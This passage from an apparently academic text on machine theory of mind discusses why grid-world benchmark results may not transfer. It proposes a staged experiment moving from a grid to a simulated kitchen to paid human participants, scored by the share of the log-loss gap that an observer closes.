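Failures on a grid can also be informative. A method that cannot recognize a preference when it sees the whole board and the agent has only two choices is unlikely to recognize one in a crowded kitchen. But an experimenter first has to check that the grid itself didn't cause the failure. The networks in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark may have struggled because the walks were longer than those in training, and the Standoff networks failed on unfamiliar sequences even without an opponent. Even the SymmToM oracle did badly on large boards.

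An experimenter can also conclude that one method beats another under stated conditions, such as a certain number of groups or a known β, but the ranking may change under other conditions. For example, an inverted planner may lose its lead over a neural network when the agents make mistakes unlike any in its model of the agents.

An observer's accuracy on grid agents does not establish its accuracy on people or advanced AI agents. Suppose an observer gets 90% right with 1,000 new grid agents. The sampling error is about 2 percentage points in either direction, but that margin applies only to agents from the same program. It does not apply to people, because the test did not sample them.

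### An experiment to measure transfer

To test how much carries over, an experimenter could put the same agents in two settings. The same hidden parameters would govern an agent's walks on a grid and its choices in a simulated kitchen with dozens of objects. The observer would watch an agent on the grid and predict what it does in the kitchen. In a keynote described in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and argued that generalizing a person's traits across contexts is the core of theory of mind.

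The kitchen would come in six versions, so that the experimenter could see which advantage matters most.

| Version | What the observer faces |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A full view, a list of goals, familiar kinds of agent, honest targets |
| Partial view | A camera that covers one part of the kitchen |
| Open goals | No list, and some goals that never occurred on the grid |
| New agents | Agents that plan or learn in a way absent from training |
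| Misleading targets | Agents that earn more if the observer guesses wrong |
| All changes | Everything above except the baseline |

Raw accuracy would be hard to compare between settings, because a kitchen offers more possible actions. A better measure is the share of the gap that the observer closes between a baseline that has seen no past behaviour and the best available predictor:

$$\text{share} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{observer}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

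*L* is log loss. The observer that scored 0.50 earlier closed 74% of the gap on its grid. If the baseline's loss in the kitchen were 1.20, the best predictor's 0.50 and the observer's 1.03, the observer would close 24% of the gap, about a third as much. The best predictor in the kitchen would probably have to be a large model trained on many more examples.

The experimenter should test each observer twice, first with no training beyond the grid and then after further training in the kitchen. If the observer succeeds only after the further training, its architecture has transferred but not its learned knowledge. The experimenter should also have the observer fetch an object for the agent and measure the agent's regret, in case the observer predicts well but does not act on its predictions.

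To see whether grid scores are useful for choosing between observers, the experimenter could test a dozen observers and correlate their grid scores with their kitchen scores. Testing a single observer cannot show this. With twelve observers, a correlation below about 0.58 would not be statistically significant, so the test could miss a moderate relationship.

The last stage would replace the programmed agents with people. The experimenter could give each participant a private price list and pay them for the objects they collect, minus a charge for each step. Because the experimenter sets the prices, they can still check the observer's inferences against the true rewards. Participants may also have their own tastes, so the payments need to be large enough to outweigh these. This would test whether an observer can handle human planning and mistakes, although it would still be inferring rewards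 that the experimenter had assigned.
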